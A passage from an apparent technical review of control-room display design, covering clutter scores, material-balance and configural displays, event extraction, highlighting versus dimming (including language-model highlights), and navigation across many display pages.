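The instructions probably account for some of the difference. Chu and colleagues asked about "the amount of detail or intricacy" and told people to use only what was in the image, while Ellemose and Elmqvist asked for a first impression of complexity. A lay reader may find a sparse chart complex because it is unfamiliar, and an edge detector doesn't measure familiarity. Neither study measured whether people could use the charts.

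### The objection from organization

Edward Tufte, a writer on data graphics, blames clutter on bad design rather than on the amount of information. This resembles Woods and colleagues' objection to counting marks. But Tufte's best-known measure, the data-ink ratio, is also a count. It is the share of a graphic's ink that presents data. Ellemose and Elmqvist point out that maximizing it does not guarantee a better chart, partly because readers already know the conventional design. For example, Tufte reduced the familiar box plot to two lines and a dot, which readers have to learn to read.

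Defenders of image measures can reply that these measures do more than count. Feature congestion depends on how features vary within each neighborhood, so sorting a jumble of colored icons by color should lower it. *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes* describes the proto-object model, which merges similar neighboring pixels into patches and counts the patches, a method closer to how people see objects.

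For *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, Wang and Gao (2026) had 48 adults look for a folder in pictures of an office whose desks stood in a grid, in clusters or at random. Edge density and feature congestion rose as the researchers added objects, but neither differed significantly between layouts. In the most cluttered scenes, however, people's gaze moved between regions an average of 0.89 times before reaching the folder in the grid, 2.20 times in the clusters and 6.39 times in the random layout.

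This supports Tufte and Woods, with some reservations. The check on the scores used only 27 pictures, and feature congestion may have varied somewhat with layout. The grid limited the slowdown from clutter when the folder was black and hard to see, but not when it was red, and accuracy was about 82 percent in every layout.

A more serious difficulty is that these measures don't account for what the readings mean. Shuffling the readings in the grouped panel among its 15 positions would leave the columns just as tidy and the density unchanged, and would barely change edge density or feature congestion. But the operator could no longer rule out a whole column after reading one item. No pixel-based measure can detect this loss unless someone also supplies the meanings of the labels, as Sourulahti and Jokinen do for their model.

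In *Visual clutter*, Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026) varied the number of items, their arrangement and the complexity of the surface beneath them. All three contributed to clutter, but human judgments and computed scores each reflected only some of them, so the researchers recommend using both.

### When to use a score

Scores work best for comparing versions of the same display. If an update raises the edge density of a pump overview by 40 percent, someone should review it before operators use it. Software can also score hundreds of screens overnight and pick out the few that need a proper test. In both cases, the type of display, the image size and the scoring code should stay the same.

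A universal limit is much harder to defend. A nautical chart and a list of alarms differ in too many ways for one number to suit both, and a blank screen would meet any limit. A team trying to meet a limit may also be tempted to remove readings that operators will need one day. A low score does not show that operators will notice something they were not looking for.

Before a redesign, the designer can choose ten or twenty items that operators need and time several operators as they find each one. She should record misses separately from search times, since the icon experiment showed that the two can diverge. After the redesign, she should repeat the test with comparable items. If the score falls but the search times and misses do not, the redesign has probably not helped.

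## Organizing a display around relationships, events and contrasts

An operator who reads that a tank's level is 1.97 meters can't tell whether anything is wrong. She also needs to know how full the tank should be, whether the level is rising or falling, and how much water is going in and out. Designers have four main ways to put such context on the display. They can show a value with its limits, target and recent history, group data that help answer the same question, have the computer pick out events, or show how far the process is from a plan, a norm or a prediction.

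### A leaking tank

The numbers in this example are invented. A water tank has straight sides and a floor area of 10 square meters, so each centimeter of depth holds 100 liters. At 10:00 the water was 2.00 meters deep, and the operator began filling the tank to 2.10 meters. At 10:30 her screen lists four readings:

| Reading | Value |
|---|---|
| Inflow | 120 liters per minute |
| Outflow | 100 liters per minute |
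| Level | 1.97 meters |
| Drain valve | Closed |

None of these values is alarming, but they are inconsistent. With 20 liters a minute more coming in than going out, the tank should have gained 600 liters in half an hour and risen by 6 centimeters, but it has fallen by 3. To notice this, the operator has to subtract one flow from the other, remember the level at 10:00 and convert liters into centimeters. At this rate, the level won't reach the alarm threshold of 1.50 meters until 18:20, after 15,000 liters have leaked out.

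### Limits, targets and recent course

The easiest improvement is to draw the level as a line over the past hour, with the alarm limits and the 2.10-meter target marked on the same scale. The operator would see the level moving away from its target. She still couldn't tell whether there was a leak, since the level also falls when the outflow increases, but she would have a reason to look for the cause.

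The scale of an axis affects which changes operators notice. A 3-centimeter drop in water level takes up 1 percent of the height of an axis from 0 to 3 meters and is easy to miss. On an axis from 1.90 to 2.10 meters it takes up 15 percent, but ripples may then be mistaken for a real change.

Units can also give context. *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness, Performance* (Bowden, 2014) quotes US Chemical Safety Board findings on the 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia. The plant's old control system showed the level in a vessel as "percent full", while the new one showed it in gallons. An operator who sees 95 percent knows the vessel is nearly full, but one who sees gallons has to remember the vessel's size to know that.

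### Grouping data by the question they answer

The operator needs to know where the water is going. She can work this out by combining her four readings, but a control system that sorts data by instrument type may put flows on one page, levels on another and valves on a third.

Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, liquid kept flowing into a tower that the operators should have been emptying into storage. According to the findings that Bowden quotes, the control system did not show the flows in and out on the same screen or calculate a material balance, which made it harder for the operator to recognize the problem.

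A material balance, or mass balance, compares what goes into a vessel with what comes out and what stays inside. For the tank:

unexplained flow = inflow − outflow − rate of gain in the tank

The tank has lost 300 liters in 30 minutes, so its rate of gain is −10 liters a minute. The unexplained flow is 120 − 100 + 10, or 30 liters a minute. A display can draw the same calculation as two bars:

```
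Each character = 10 liters per minute

Normal filling
  Supply   IIIIIIIIIIII      120 from the inlet
  Use      OOOOOOOOOOTT      100 to the outlet, 20 into the tank

At 10:30
  Supply   IIIIIIIIIIIIT     120 from the inlet, 10 from the tank
  Use      OOOOOOOOOO???     100 to the outlet, 30 unexplained
```

Water is conserved, so the bars should always be the same length once the display has accounted for all of it. The question marks fill any gap. The display should show the state of the drain valve right beside them, because an open valve would explain the gap without a fault.

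A gap does not prove a leak. The display would look the same if the inlet meter read 120 when the true flow was 90. The drain valve might also be open while its indicator shows it as closed. The display narrows the search to a few possibilities, which someone still has to check on site.

Small instrument errors also produce gaps. Suppose each flow meter can be off by 2 percent and each level reading by half a centimeter. At worst, the flow errors add up to 4.4 liters a minute, and the change in level is off by a centimeter, or 100 liters. Over 30 minutes, the level error averages 3.3 liters a minute, which brings the total possible error to 7.7, so a gap of 30 is clearly real. Over 5 minutes, the level error averages 20 liters a minute, and the same gap barely exceeds the total possible error of about 24. A designer who wants earlier warnings has to buy better instruments or accept more false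 warnings.

The experimental evidence on grouping is weaker than the accident reports might suggest. Bowden had 24 people watch eight simulated processes while taking a reading test. The four displays showed the data as numbers or graphics, arranged either by type of variable or around a drawing of the equipment. Average situation awareness scores ranged from 75 to 80 percent and did not differ significantly between displays. When people had to predict which process would go wrong next, they picked one of the two worst in 89 percent of cases with graphics and 80 percent with numbers. This was the only significant result among eight comparisons of that kind, so it may be due to chance.

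Bowden concludes that how data are presented matters little or not at all. That conclusion is too strong for a study of this size, and neither arrangement grouped data by the question an operator needs to answer. Grouping all the temperatures together, for example, doesn't help an operator find missing water.

Bowden also describes a 2012 experiment by Tharanathan and colleagues, in which experienced operators perceived and understood the state of a plant better with a functional overview than with a schematic one. The functional overview grouped its indicators, while the schematic one placed numbers where they belonged in a diagram of the process. But the functional overview also had new colored indicators that the schematic one lacked, so the grouping may not explain the result. The operators were also watching a recording, so they could not intervene.

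### Departures from a plan, a norm or a prediction

A display can also do the comparison for the operator and show only the difference. For the tank, the computer can predict the level from the measured flows:

| Time | Predicted level | Actual level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 0 |
| 10:10 | 2.02 m | 1.99 m | −3 cm |
| 10:20 | 2.04 m | 1.98 m | −6 cm |
| 10:30 | 2.06 m | 1.97 m | −9 cm |

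The difference grows three times as fast as the level falls, so the leak is easier to see here than in the level itself.

The choice of standard determines which faults become visible. Suppose the level has ranged between 1.90 and 2.10 meters all week. A reading of 1.97 is ordinary for that range, but it is 9 centimeters behind the plan, which was to gain 2 centimeters every ten minutes. The tank could also fall behind the plan for a harmless reason. If customers had drawn more water and raised the outflow to 120 liters a minute, a tank without a leak would have stayed at 2.00 meters, which is 6 centimeters behind plan but matches the level predicted from the flows. Only a comparison with that prediction distinguishes the leak from the extra demand.

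A norm is useful even when nobody has a good model of the process, because the computer can calculate it from past readings. But a slow or long-standing fault can become part of the norm. At Three Mile Island, a leaky valve led operators to regard a high drain pipe temperature as normal, and a norm calculated by continually averaging recent readings can shift in the same way.

### Extracting events from a stream of readings

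If the four instruments report every ten seconds, they produce 720 values in half an hour. An experienced operator would sum them up in a sentence: the tank began losing water at 10:00, although nobody had opened the drain. She is describing an event, meaning a pattern of change over time that has some significance for the work. A program could extract this one in four steps:

1. It averages the level over a few minutes so that ripples don't count.
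2. It compares the trend in the level with the trend that the flows imply.
3. If the two disagree by more than a set amount for several minutes, it records when the disagreement began.
4. It checks the drain valve and labels the event "draining" if the valve is open or "unexplained loss" if it is closed.

Some events produce no direct sensor reading. Few electrical devices on the Space Shuttle had a sensor to show whether they were on, so mission control staff inferred it from characteristic fluctuations in current and voltage, as Cleghorn, Laird and colleagues describe. Software is well suited to recognizing such patterns. It can also combine simple events into larger ones. *Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring* (Fitzgerald, Firby and Phillips) describes a prototype monitor that did this for a water recovery system at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

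Choosing which events to name is harder. Engineers tend to choose those that are easy to compute, and experts often can't list the ones they use, because they recognize them without much thought. Woods and two co-workers therefore borrowed a method from research on social perception, in which people watch something unfold and mark the meaningful events as they notice them. They tried it on experienced practitioners, using a scenario from a real field of work, to see which changes in the data the practitioners treated as events.

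*Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception*, a study of sports fans, shows how such marking works. The study had 37 people watch a football match and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ended and another began. The instructions stressed that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers placed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second around each press and added the curves. The sum has a tall peak where many people pressed at nearly the same time and low bumps where presses were scattered.

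A designer could do the same with five or ten operators and a replay of plant data. The peaks would be good candidates for events the computer should extract. A lone press might be a slip, or it might come from the one operator who saw the problem early, so it would be worth asking her what she noticed. The work by Woods and his co-workers was a first trial of a method for finding events, and it doesn't show that operators do better when a display presents those events.

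The threshold for an event can also be disputed. Anesthesia monitors, for example, have lacked a standard for how large a leak in the breathing circuit must be to count as significant. If the threshold is too low, the list of events can itself overload the operator, but if it is too high, the program omits early signs.

### When separate values form a shape

A configural display draws several values so that together they form a shape, which a fault distorts. The fault is revealed by a change in an emergent feature, a property of the whole shape that no single part has. In the tank display, this feature is the equal length of the bars.

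A better-known design is a polygon. Each variable has a spoke from the center, and the designer scales the spokes so that normal values all lie at the same distance. Lines join the current values on neighboring spokes. With eight variables, a healthy plant produces a regular octagon, and a dent or a spike shows which variable is abnormal. Different faults may produce different shapes that operators learn to recognize.

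In experiments in the 1980s, the psychologists Melody Carswell and Christopher Wickens had people monitor systems whose variables were related. A triangle built from the variables helped people notice when the relationship broke down, but separate bars were better for checking individual values. Many researchers took this to mean that a display should show data as a single object whenever people have to combine them.

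In 1989, Penelope Sanderson, John Flach and colleagues found that people detected failures better with bars than with a triangle. The tops of the bars formed a straight line when the system was normal, and a break in a straight line is easy to see. So bars can have emergent features too, and such a feature is useful when it corresponds to something the operator needs to know.

Polygons often fail this test because some of their most striking features mean nothing. With four spokes at right angles, the area is half the sum of the products of neighboring values. If the values are 2, 2, 1 and 1 in that order, the area is 4.5. If the designer reorders the spokes to give 2, 1, 2 and 1, the area drops to 4 and the shape changes, although the plant is in the same state. A fault that lowers all the values in proportion is easy to miss, because the polygon shrinks but stays regular.

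Dal Vernon Reising and Sanderson got better results in 2002 when they tested a display of a pasteurization plant. *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Design for Control Room Operator Level 1* (Vargas, 2015) reports that people diagnosed faults significantly better with this display than with a conventional interface. Some found parts of it hard to use at first but came to prefer them. Its designers first analyzed which properties and relationships of the plant the interface should represent. Such an analysis often adds information that a conventional display lacks, so the shapes alone may not account for the improvement.

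### Three overviews and 48 operators

Vargas ran one of the few comparisons with people who do this work for a living. The 48 participants were control room operators at a Sasol plant in South Africa, with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each used one of three overview displays of a simulated crude oil unit, so there were 16 operators per display. The three design teams had started from the same analysis of the plant:

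- **Calm Water** shows the whole plant as a horizontal line that stays flat when all is well. A reading that is too high raises a peak, one that is too low makes a valley, and a yellow or red tag names it.
- **Heat Map** gives each reading a colored box, red for high and blue for low, with darker shades for larger deviations. A strip beside it shows the past six minutes.
- **Visual Thesaurus** imitates traditional gauges, with a different shape for each type of reading and a colored outline when something is wrong.

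Whenever a reading changed state, the operators had to click a button before the reading returned to normal, while also looking after an unrelated process on another screen. Occasionally the screens went blank and the operators answered questions about the state of the plant.

| Average result | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations caught | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
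| Score on part of the other task (0–100) | 58 | 44 | 52 |
| Correct answers about the plant | 33% | 40% | 42% |

Calm Water was significantly better than Heat Map and Visual Thesaurus at helping operators catch deviations, and Visual Thesaurus was significantly slower than the other two. On the other task, only Calm Water and Heat Map differed significantly. The displays did not differ significantly in how well operators understood the plant, though Calm Water had the lowest average.

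Vargas thinks much of Calm Water's lead probably came from its buttons, although a flat line that deforms is a good emergent feature. The buttons were all in a row at the top, and a button's label turned bold when its reading deviated from normal. Vargas notes that designers could easily add this to the other displays. An operator could in principle have caught every deviation by watching for bold print. Vargas considers it unlikely that operators did only that, but the eye tracker that might have shown where they looked failed. Every operator also had a schematic overview on the screen above and could respond there instead.

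The deviations also came unrealistically fast. Each nine-minute session had between 24 and 47 of them, or 160 to 313 an hour, whereas Vargas cites an estimate of about 3 abnormal events an hour in a normal week and 53 during an upset. The fast pace probably helps explain why even the best group missed nearly two-thirds of the deviations.

The scenarios also gave operators no reason to use the Heat Map's history strips, so the study doesn't test whether recent history helps. Most importantly, it mostly measured how well operators noticed and acknowledged a change. Displays show relationships mainly to help operators work out what a change means, and the experiment provides little evidence about that.

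### Faults that nobody foresaw

All four techniques require the designer to decide in advance which readings belong together, which changes count as events and what the process should be doing. The display may have no place for a fault the designer did not foresee, and its tidy picture may then reassure an operator who would have been uneasy looking at a plain list of readings.

Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente had this problem in mind when they proposed ecological interface design in 1989. As Vargas explains, its main goal is to help people cope with situations that the designers did not foresee and for which there are no procedures. The designer doesn't begin with a list of faults. She describes the plant at five levels:

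1. the purpose of the plant
2. the flows of mass and energy that serve that purpose
3. the general functions, such as heating or storing, that produce those flows
4. the equipment that carries out the functions
5. the location and appearance of the equipment

The display then shows the constraints that hold at these levels and how the levels connect.

For example, the tank display can reveal leaks its designer never imagined, which a program that recognized only known leaks would miss. A cracked weld, a corroded pipe and theft through a hose all take water out of the tank without passing it through the outlet meter. Because mass is conserved whatever the cause, they all produce the same gap between the bars.

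But the display covers only the laws its designer included and the quantities the plant measures. If someone connects the inlet to the wrong supply and the tank fills with a solvent, the flows and the level can still agree, and then the bars will be the same length and the display will look normal. An energy balance might reveal the mistake if the solvent arrived at a different temperature. Otherwise, detecting it requires a measurement of what the liquid is, and a designer who never considered that the wrong liquid might enter the tank probably didn't ask for one.

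This objection applies most to named events, because the program reports only what someone has defined. It applies less to departures from a norm, because the program can detect a change in any measured variable whatever the cause, but it will also report many harmless changes. A sensible compromise is to have the program report unexplained changes alongside the events it can name, and to keep the separate readings easy to access. The operator who suspects the wrong liquid can then check the temperature, even though the designer saw no reason to put it beside the level.

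## Choosing between removing, dimming and highlighting

Even a well-organized display may hold more than an operator can look at in the time she has. Software can help by removing the less important items, dimming them or highlighting the important ones. The choice between these methods matters mainly because the software sometimes ranks items incorrectly, and it depends largely on what happens to an item that is wrongly ranked as unimportant.

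### What happens to a misjudged item

Suppose an alarm list has 40 entries and a program picks out the ten that seem most urgent. It has probably misclassified some of the other 30.

| What the program does | Where a misjudged entry ends up | How the operator can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the other 30 | Nowhere | She can't, unless another record exists |
| Moves them to a second page | Out of sight | Open the page, if she has a reason to |
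| Sorts the list by urgency | Further down | Keep reading |
| Clusters similar entries | Perhaps in an unlikely group | Check the other groups |
| Dims the other 30 | In its usual place, but fainter | Look at it |
| Highlights the ten | In its usual place | Look at it |

The first two methods depend heavily on the machine being right, because the operator works only with what it selected. Summaries do too. Sorting, clustering, dimming and highlighting depend on it less, since the operator can still see the machine's mistakes and correct them. Highlighting is also the clearest example of positive selectivity, which means selecting by emphasis. Machine-learned highlighting of patient data works the same way.

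But an operator who never looks past the ten highlighted entries is in effect using a filter.

### The arithmetic of highlighting

Highlighting validity is the probability that the item a person needs is among those highlighted. Suppose the operator needs one of the 40 entries, reads the ten highlighted ones first and then reads the rest, in no special order within each group. If the highlighting is right, she reads 5.5 entries on average. If it is wrong, she reads all ten and then an average of 15.5 more, or 25.5 in total. With validity v:

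average number read = 5.5v + 25.5(1 − v)

| Validity | Average number read if she keeps going | Targets missed if she stops after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 | 0% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 15.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 20.5 | 75% |
| No highlighting | 20.5 | – |

At 25 percent validity the highlighting is useless, because ten entries chosen at random would include the right one a quarter of the time. In general, highlighting saves reading only if its validity exceeds the share of items highlighted.

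In *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989) looked for which options to highlight to make the average search as short as possible. In the simple model above, highlighting an eleventh entry shortens the average search if that entry has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being the one she needs. A designer should not follow this rule too far, because highlighted items stop standing out when there are many.

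Highlighting doesn't save the operator any reading when the list doesn't contain what she is looking for, because she has to read all 40 entries to be sure it isn't there.

### Experiments with unreliable highlights

People don't always read highlighted items first, although the arithmetic assumes they do. *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition* (Conejo, 1998) describes a test of this by Fisher and his co-workers. People looked for a word among other words, and they were slower when the highlighting was valid in 25 percent of cases than when it was valid in 75 percent. The researchers proposed that people search the highlighted words first, then the whole display, and, if they still haven't found the target, check the highlighted words again before giving up.

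Fisher and Tan then found what they called the highlighting paradox. At 50 percent validity, people were never faster with highlighting than without it, and were sometimes slower. The same people were faster when the highlighting was always right. This suggests that they did not always start with the highlighted option when they knew it was often wrong. According to Philipsen, some types of highlighting slowed people down at 50 percent validity, but color did not.

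The size of the display probably explains part of the paradox. With five options and one highlighted, 50 percent validity cuts the average number read from 3 to 2.25. A brief hesitation over whether to trust the highlight could take as long as reading the options skipped. With 40 options and one highlighted, the average drops from 20.5 to 11, so the same hesitation would offset much less of the time saved.

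In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested highlighting on realistic Space Shuttle screens, in both the existing format and an improved one. Half of the highlighting was valid. As Conejo reports, highlighting made no significant difference on the improved screens. On the poorly formatted ones, valid highlighting helped people and invalid highlighting hindered them very little. A designer should therefore fix the layout first, since highlighting may then add little.

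From these studies Conejo drew the rule that highlighting should be valid at least 50 percent of the time. The rule considers only search time, and Conejo's own experiment shows why it is not enough when a mistake could mean attacking the wrong building. Eighteen private pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches and used an electronic map to find a target on the ground. When the map highlighted a target, it was the right one 60 percent of the time. Valid highlighting gave no significant benefit, while invalid highlighting made performance worse, although the pilots knew that the map might be wrong. Making a nearby landmark blink, so that they could check their position, did not help enough. Conejo advises against highlighting targets unless the highlights are guaranteed to be accurate.

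### Dimming maps and aircraft

Dimming is useful when people need the less important data as background. In 1997, Yeh and Wickens compared color, intensity and decluttering on electronic maps. Conejo reports that people were faster and more accurate with highlighting, and that color was slightly more effective than intensity.

In *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps*, Martens, Wickens and colleagues (2004) had people dispatch vehicles to destinations. They varied the brightness of the vehicles in one experiment and of the destinations in the other. Some questions concerned only vehicles or only destinations, while others required people to combine the two. The researchers concluded that dimming one kind of data can declutter a map without removing anything. Removing the destinations would declutter the map further, but a dispatcher could no longer use it to decide which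 vehicle is closest to a destination.

The best evidence for dimming in supervisory work comes from the US Navy. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), St John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced Navy users watch a crowded simulated airspace and respond to threats. A program continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Responses to threatening aircraft were 25 percent more timely than on an ordinary display, and improved most for threats toward the edges of the screen. All but two users preferred the display with dimming.

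The users spot-checked the program's ratings, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered significant threats. This is how a weak commitment should work, because the program helped them decide where to look and they made the judgment themselves. Less experienced people might not check as carefully. St John and colleagues compared dimming with an ordinary display, so their result doesn't show that dimming is better than removal.

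Dimming also requires a threshold for how threatening an aircraft must be to stay undimmed. *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation*, a companion report by Feher, compared a medium threshold with a high one. A higher threshold clears the display more by dimming more aircraft, including more of those that turn out to matter.

### Highlights can narrow attention

The main objection to highlighting is that people may overlook data that isn't highlighted. If highlights draw the eye strongly enough, leaving the rest on the screen is little better than deleting it.

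Research on medical images strongly supports this objection. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews several studies. In a 1993 study, radiology residents looked briefly at chest X-rays with one region circled. They got better at telling tumors from other things inside the circle and worse at detecting tumors outside it. In a 2004 study, marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. Eye tracking in a later laboratory experiment confirmed that highlights narrowed the area people searched.

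The accuracy of the marking software matters too. Board-certified radiologists did better with a program that marked 90 percent of the true targets and averaged one false mark for every two images. With less accurate programs they did worse than with none, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked targets.

One remedy is to delay the highlights. In another 2004 study, marks that appeared with the image impaired radiologists' performance, but marks that appeared after their first reading had little effect. The delay avoided the harm but also seems to have removed most of the benefit.

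Kneusel and Mozer propose soft highlighting, in which an item stands out more the more confident the software is. Hard highlighting treats everything above a threshold alike, so an item that just passed looks the same as one that passed easily. In one experiment comparing the two, 41 people had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. The simulated software was weak, but people found more targets with soft highlighting, with a small to medium advantage.

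In another experiment, the arrays contained at most two targets and people decided when to stop searching. Accurate soft highlights made them faster without making them miss more targets. But the experiment didn't include hard highlights, so it can't show that soft highlights cause fewer misses than hard ones. The task, finding a 2, was also much easier than recognizing a tumor.

### Highlights from language models

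A language model can highlight the parts of a document or an answer that seem to matter. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) compares models' rankings of text with what readers marked. When the comparison controlled for the position and length of passages, the models recovered about twice as much of the readers' choices as simple word-based methods did. But readers can mark only what they recognize as important, so this result doesn't show that a model would highlight a detail whose importance emerges later.

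Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, used a language model to choose which words to dim. The model repeatedly shortened each sentence while keeping it grammatical, and the display used the lightest gray for the words the model cut first. Eighteen people read passages from a graduate admissions test and answered questions about them. With the dimmed text, they scored higher than with plain text and finished in about 8 minutes instead of 9¼.

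The researchers also tested a version that dimmed common words. It grayed out a similar share of the text, but people scored lower with it than with plain text. Every word was still legible, so software can do harm by emphasizing the wrong things even when it hides nothing.

Highlights can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), language models answered arithmetic and reading questions and highlighted the facts they had used in both the question and the answer. Sixty-three students judged whether answers were correct, some with the highlights and some without. With highlights, they took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They recognized 84 percent of the correct answers instead of 79 percent, but caught only 55 percent of the wrong ones instead of 72 percent.

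Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which is far more than people would usually meet. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers of which 900 were correct, the students would make these mistakes:

| Mistake | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct answer | 140 | 191 |
| Accepting a wrong answer | 45 | 28 |
| Total | 185 | 219 |

Highlights reduce the total number of mistakes once the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. But people still let through more wrong answers with highlights, and as models improve, the total will increasingly hide this. The students' results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain. Highlights may be worthwhile for a homework helper, but probably not for someone whose job is to catch the model's errors.

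*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar problem with explanations. Passages retrieved from the source document and explanations written by a language model both helped people check answers faster. But the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and become worse at detecting wrong ones. This favors highlighting the original evidence over adding a model's explanation of it.

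Software can highlight doubtful passages instead of important ones. *SpanUQ* (2026) does this with claims a model seems uncertain about, but warns that readers may take the unmarked text as checked. The method is weakest where a model confidently repeats the same false claim, because that claim gets little or no highlighting.

### Rules for choosing

A designer can compare the reading that a filter saves with the items it makes people miss. In the earlier example, ten of the 40 entries in a list are highlighted, validity is 90 percent, and each entry takes two seconds to read. If every list contains something important, an operator who reads only the highlighted entries saves about 1.5 entries per list compared with one who goes on to the others when necessary. Over ten lists, she saves about 31 seconds of reading but misses one important item, which hardly any control room should accept.

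If only one list in 100 contains something important, the result is very different. Over 1,000 lists she still misses one important item, but she avoids reading almost 30,000 entries, which would take more than 16 hours. This is the best argument for filters, and it also explains why people stop reading unhighlighted entries even when the designer expects them to continue. Highlighting protects against missed items only if somebody has time to read those entries.

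Removal is reasonable for items that stay unimportant in every situation, such as exact duplicates, and for large volumes of items where missing one does little harm. The designer should keep the removed items where people can retrieve them, and someone should regularly read a random sample of them to learn how often the filter is wrong.

When an item's importance changes with the situation, dimming or highlighting it is safer than removing it. Dimming suits maps and other displays where the background helps people interpret the rest, as long as the dimmed background is still readable. Highlighting suits displays where a few of many items are likely to matter and the others must keep their normal appearance. If the software produces a reliable measure of confidence, graded emphasis is probably better than a sharp cutoff.

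Before adding highlights, the designer should measure their validity on past cases and compare it with the share of items highlighted, checking rare, serious cases separately. A program that highlights the right item in 95 percent of routine faults and 20 percent of unusual ones will have a high average validity if nearly all faults are routine. But if it highlights a quarter of the items, an operator facing an unusual fault would do better with no highlighting.

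## Moving between many displays without losing one's place

Dimming and highlighting help only with data that are on the screen, and in a modern control room most of the data are on pages that nobody has open. In older control rooms, each reading had its own gauge, always in the same place, and operators walked along the panels to check the gauges. A computer-based control room may have thousands of display pages and only a few monitors. If a plant has 1,000 pages and the operators can open six at once, they see 0.6 percent of them at a time.

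Woods and his co-workers use the term "keyhole effect" for the difficulty of understanding a large data space through a screen that shows a small part of it at a time. The operator has to know what the hidden pages contain, decide which one she needs and find it, all while the process keeps changing.

### The cost of thinner pages

Suppose a job requires 24 readings, and the operator has one monitor. If all 24 are on one page, she can compare any two of them at a glance, and there are 276 such pairs. If a designer spreads the readings over four pages of six, each page would score as less cluttered, but only 60 pairs would still share a page. For the other 216, or 78 percent, she would have to remember one reading while she opens the page with the other.

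How often an operator must switch between pages depends on how the designer divides the readings among them. If each page holds the readings she needs to answer one question, she will seldom have to compare readings on different pages. But if the pages are organized by equipment and a task involves several pieces of it, she may flip back and forth between the same pages, which researchers call display thrashing.

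The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated such problems in a two-volume study in 2002. The NRC's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* gives the main findings, and O'Hara, Brown and colleagues give the details in a second volume with the same title. They cite a survey of power plants in eight European countries, where operators had trouble finding information on displays organized by plant system, especially in unusual situations. The NRC favors adding displays organized around tasks while keeping the system displays for faults nobody planned for.

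The study also notes that operators found some displays crowded at first but, with experience, came to like them and worked well with them. A dense page that an operator uses every day may therefore serve her better than four sparse ones.

### What operators do about the keyhole

Besides running the plant, operators have to manage the interface by opening pages, moving windows and setting up graphs. This work can draw their attention away from the plant, but if they skip it, they miss whatever is on the pages they did not open.

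An experiment by Hsu and Shen in 1992 illustrates the loss of attention. Thirty engineers made decisions for a simulated factory floor, using overlapping windows, windows side by side on one monitor, or two monitors. Those with overlapping windows were the slowest and about 8 to 12 percent less accurate. Lost time alone should not have reduced accuracy, so O'Hara and colleagues suspect that rearranging windows also interfered with the engineers' reasoning.

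Operators sometimes avoid moving between displays. In one NRC simulator study, six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials. When the alarm list outgrew one screen, some operators stopped scrolling through it as they got busier. Under heavy workload, the crews generally stopped using the list and watched the alarm tiles, which had fixed positions. In another study, five crews chose a set of trend plots at the start of each session and rarely changed them. Anesthesiologists using a new computerized patient monitor similarly arranged the important variables so that they could see them together, then left them there.

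Leaving a page unopened is often sensible, since opening it takes time and may cover a graph that the operator is using. But leaving it unopened is risky when something unexpected happens.

Operators can get lost when they look for a page. In 1985, Elm and Woods described a test of emergency procedures that developers had moved from paper to linked computer pages. Experienced plant operators, procedure writers and people who knew the software all got lost during a simulated accident. Some had diagnosed the fault and knew the right response, but could not find the steps. At the Millstone nuclear plant, operators who got lost left the display system and started again from the top page. The developers then added "previous" buttons and a menu of the last six displays.

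When operators can put any page on any monitor, they may also reach for the wrong controls. O'Hara and colleagues retell a case from Moray, who described a control console for a ship with two engines. The controls for the port engine were on the left and those for the starboard engine on the right, but a sailor could call up data about either engine on any of the screens above. During a simulation, a sailor opened a display for one engine above the controls for the other, studied it, and then tried for nearly half a minute to shut down the engine with the wrong controls. He concluded that the simulator was broken. At sea, one engine would have slowed sharply while the other ran at full throttle.

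These observations agree, but the NRC found very few studies designed to examine the question. The evidence that operators avoid opening pages is much stronger than the evidence on how often they miss something important as a result. The study's conclusion that this could affect plant safety is based on experts' assessment of a hypothetical control room, not on a count of actual accidents.

### Visual momentum

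Visual momentum is the degree to which an interface helps a person carry understanding from one view to the next. In 1984, Woods took the term from research on how people watch films and applied it to computer displays. A cut in a film replaces the whole picture, but viewers can usually follow it because a good editor gives them enough to connect one shot with the next. When an interface has low visual momentum, the operator has to work out where she is before she can interpret the data.

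Bennett and Flach (2012), in *Visual Momentum Redux*, extend the idea of visual momentum from moves between screens to moves within a screen and even within a single display.

With no help at all, a new page simply replaces the old one. Woods's techniques improve on this to different degrees. Here they are from weakest to strongest, for an operator who moves from the page for pump A to the page for pump B:

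1. **Fixed format.** All pump pages have the same layout, so she knows where to find the pressure. Nothing on the page shows how the two pumps are connected, though, and she may mistake one page for the other.
2. **Overview.** A summary of the whole plant stays in view and marks the part she has open. Woods called this a long shot, after the wide shot that shows where a scene takes place. It is much more useful if it also shows the state of the plant, because a bare map of the pages gives her no reason to visit any of them.
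3. **Landmarks.** Both pages include something she recognizes at once, such as the tank that both pumps fill.
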